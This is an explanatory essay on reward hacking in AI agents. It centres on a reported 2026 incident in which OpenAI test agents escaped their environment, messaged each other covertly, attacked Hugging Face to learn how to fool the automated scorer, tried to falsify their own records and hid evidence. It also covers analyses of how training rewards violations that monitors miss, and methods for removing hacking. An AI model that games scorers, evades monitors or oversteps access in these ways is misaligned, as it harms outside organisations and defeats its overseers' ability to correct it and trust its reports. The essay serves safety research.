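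Brendan Long replied to Hoang with a link to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* and compared the model to a genie that needs extremely precise wording. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which ones worked, but someone using an AI for practical purposes has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. A user who leaves a gap in the request gets an unintended result whether the model misread the request or searched for a loophole. Clearer wording fixes a misreading, but a model that searches for loopholes will move on to the next one.

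### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent research model that OpenAI used only internally. The test, called ExploitGym, asks a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack inside a closed environment. Agents running on the two models got out of that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

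According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

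The agents could already produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although early accounts assumed that they were looking for the answers to the test. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

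Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that OpenAI hadn't realised were impossible. Forlini reports that the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of those the agents discussed, so a task in that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it. As in o3's chess games, no ordinary path could reach the target, so only unintended ones were left.

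OpenAI's explanation has two main parts, reward hacking and persistence. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen in training, but some still slip through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable. In its technical report, quoted by Reece (2026), the company says its agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky strategies as they used more reasoning effort. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a section headed "Difficult tasks without a safe exit".

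According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of the test. This is a practical example of the gap between knowing what people want and caring about it. The agents joined in because they thought the shared research on cheating would be useful and were inclined to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a system that maximised only its own score would not do.

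At least one agent declined to take part after reasoning that the others' activity was malicious. Refusals seem to have been uncommon, since more than 90% of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined the attack. Some of the remaining agents, about 50 at most, may have held back for other reasons.

### A small paperclip story or a badly built test

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the attack to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into them. He rejects the defence that the AI was only doing what it was told, because that was equally true of the paperclip maximiser. He concedes in mitigation that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and that the test environment may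 have been faulty.

Like Byrnes, Alexander thinks that imitating people restrained early language models, and that training them to succeed at long tasks such as coding and hacking gives them goals based on success. He adds that training can reinforce particular actions that serve no obvious goal. For example, GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated requests, apparently because its training had rewarded using the calculator. This fits Turner's view that reward reshapes a network without necessarily making reward its goal.

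*The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, an ndurner blog post, argues instead that this was ordinary reward hacking in a badly built test. OpenAI chose the goal, supplied the tools, switched off the guardrails and left a way out of the environment. On this view, the models acted like the 2016 boat, but on someone else's systems. Borrowing another commentator's distinction, the post calls the models "means-misaligned", because they took forbidden routes to their assigned goal, but not "ends-misaligned", because they had no other aim. It also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who saw no sign of instrumental convergence and expects developers to patch new forms of reward hacking as they appear, as they did when models cheated on coding tests.

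There is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test badly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Bad containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why so many of them attacked it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. There were attempts to cheat in other tests too. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities.

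The blog post also predates the August investigation, whose findings weaken part of its case. The agents built shared tools, gained access to more systems, recruited one another and worked on hiding evidence. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts steps like these. Bradley's point holds better for self-preservation, since Wijk and colleagues don't describe the agents resisting shutdown. In every case they saw, the agents' reasoning about false records was about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

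OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, and what it said is also disputed. Alexander assumes that it didn't mention attacks on other companies. Girish Gupta of Redwood Research, whom Ward quotes, found that ExploitGym's public prompts explicitly restrict targets and methods. If OpenAI used something similar, the agents broke a stated rule, and misreading can't explain the attack, though it might explain what Astra did at chess.

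Misunderstanding better explains some incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude was acting on a false description, so correcting it and closing the connection would address much of the problem.

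OpenAI has moved some way towards Alexander's view. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and later came to understand it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) still complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

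The two readings largely agree that the agents pursued success at a task by a route nobody intended. They differ over how reassuring it is that the models had no aims of their own. The Outcome Pump had none either, and all the harm in that story comes from the means. Calling a model "means-misaligned" is therefore reassuring only while the means available to it are limited. Bradley's hope for patches is reasonable if each patch teaches a model something general about cheating, but if a patch only blocks one route, the model switches to the nearest unblocked strategy.

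### When breaking a rule pays

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that ordinary training can teach agents to treat rules as obstacles. Baum considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

The basic condition is easy to write down. Let R be the reward for success, F the penalty, and d the chance that the monitor catches a violation. Let h be the chance of success within the rules and v the chance of success when breaking them. Breaking the rules has the higher expected reward if

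v · R − d · F > h · R, which is the same as d < (v − h) · R / F

For illustration, take a reward of 1 and a penalty of 5.

| Task | Success within the rules | Success when breaking them | Breaking them pays if the monitor catches fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | never pays |
| Hard | 20% | 90% | 14% of violations |
| Impossible | 0% | 90% | 18% of violations |

An agent needn't calculate any of this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned more reward. Suppose there are two ways to cheat on the hard task, and the monitor catches the first half the time and the second 5% of the time. On average, the first earns −1.6, the second earns 0.65, and honest work earns 0.2. Training will suppress the first way of cheating and strengthen the second. The developers will see fewer reported violations and may think the model has become safer.

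Baum writes that an agent can treat a rule either as evidence of what its developers intend or as an obstacle to get round. An agent that treated "stay inside the test environment" as evidence would infer that its developers also objected to other effects on outsiders. Both approaches produce the same behaviour when breaking the rule wouldn't increase the agent's reward, but treating the rule as an obstacle gets more reward when the monitor is weak enough.

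Rewarding results also shapes an agent's reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. If the thought "this server is probably part of the exercise" tends to lead to a violation that earns reward, the reward also strengthens the thought. Baum calls this motivated reasoning. The same process could produce a model like Astra that reads a vague phrase in whichever way helps it win, though Hoang's experiment can't show whether that happened.

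Developers also train models separately to behave well, but Baum doubts this is enough. An agent that can tell this training apart from task training may learn to respect rules only when it is being trained to behave well. It could then answer questions about safety rules perfectly and still break them during tasks. A better monitor helps for a while, but further training can teach the agent to evade it too. Baum thinks a safe method should make a model safer as training continues.

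*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that even perfect detection can fail to deter cheating, because an agent still benefits if the gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty in the example were 0.5 and the monitor caught every violation, cheating on the hard task would still earn 0.4, compared with 0.2 for honest work. For rules that no gain should outweigh, the paper recommends making the forbidden action impossible. Reducing the pressure to succeed is easier, but it only makes violations rarer.

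Rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would reduce the pressure to cheat. With a reward of 0.5 for such a report, cheating on an impossible task would be worthwhile only if the monitor caught fewer than 8% of violations, compared with 18% without the reward. Someone would have to check the reports, though, or agents would learn to describe merely difficult tasks as impossible.

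Baum's argument shows what reward favours, but the strength of the effect also depends on how often violations occur in training. A model that never tries a forbidden route can't be rewarded for it, so the restraint it learned from human writing gives some protection at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that qualitative arguments have dominated this discussion and proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. OpenAI has reported, in a passage Forlini quotes, that unintended communication between its agents "rose sharply over the course of training".

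### Failures that serve no goal

If models usually fail by pursuing the wrong target, then repeated attempts at the same task should go wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models each task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

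Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an incoherence of zero, because it is wrong in the same way every time. A model that answers 10, 14 and 18 has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of about 10.7, so its incoherence is 40%. If the answers are 6, 10 and 14, the average is right and the incoherence is 100%. An optimiser that competently pursued the wrong target would look like the model that always answers 14.

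Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen-3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variation between attempts (incoherence). Even on a single question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. Larger Qwen-3 models made fewer errors overall and were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, however, their incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this result was noisy.

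In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

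This is good evidence that many failures aren't the result of a well-organised search. It provides less evidence about reward hacking, because the tasks had clear right answers or reliable tests, so the target closely matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and they worry that if the target is badly specified, the gap between it and people's intentions will come to dominate the errors as models improve. The chess and security tests had such a gap, and the failures there were consistent. Astra used the engine 20 times out of 20, and more than 90% of the agents active during the attack quickly joined it.

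Erratic behaviour also offers less protection when many agents save and share their successes, because their attempts can then add up to an effective search. If each agent had only an independent one in 500 chance of stumbling on a way to cheat, 1,200 agents would have a 91% chance of finding at least one, and the rest could copy it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents at OpenAI together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

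Models may break some rules simply because they have lost track of them, rather than because they are looking for a way round them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Developers may be able to prevent this kind of rule-breaking with reminders or training on long tasks.

### Storing the cheating in removable parameters

Baum's analysis suggests that including a monitor's verdicts in the reward does harm, because the model then learns to avoid detection. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy called GRAFT, which uses the monitor differently. Anthropic published the work on its alignment blog, and the researchers include Alex Turner, whose arguments about reward appeared earlier.

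Developers who find a hack during reinforcement learning usually penalise it or leave the attempt containing it out of the training data. Both methods fail if the monitor keeps missing the same kinds of hack, because the missed attempts still earn full reward and the model learns from them.

GRAFT adds a separate set of parameters to the network and leaves the reward unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, training on that attempt updates only the added parameters, which the developers delete after training. Flagging a hack doesn't lower the reward, so the reward gives the model no incentive to hide its hacks from the monitor.

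Deleting the added parameters can also stop hacks that the monitor never caught, plausibly because different hacks rely on much the same behaviour. Once the added parameters make the model tend to cheat, an undetected hack needs little further change in the rest of the network. Deleting those parameters then removes the shared tendency.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports tests on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in settings where a penalty had taught models to hack undetected. Deleting parameters that had been added to the models reduced or stopped the hacking, and the models kept their improved performance on the intended tasks. In a larger test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on records of leading models at work. The records included reward hacks, but Qwen didn't learn to hack from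 them.

This method is a more direct response to the problem Baum describes than a better monitor would be, but Hu and colleagues say their experiments were limited to small models and simple monitors. The method also requires cheating to be separable from the abilities the task needs. That seems likely for a habit such as writing code that always passes its own test. Separating them would be much harder in a case like ExploitGym, where the skills the agents used against Hugging Face were the ones OpenAI was trying to measure.
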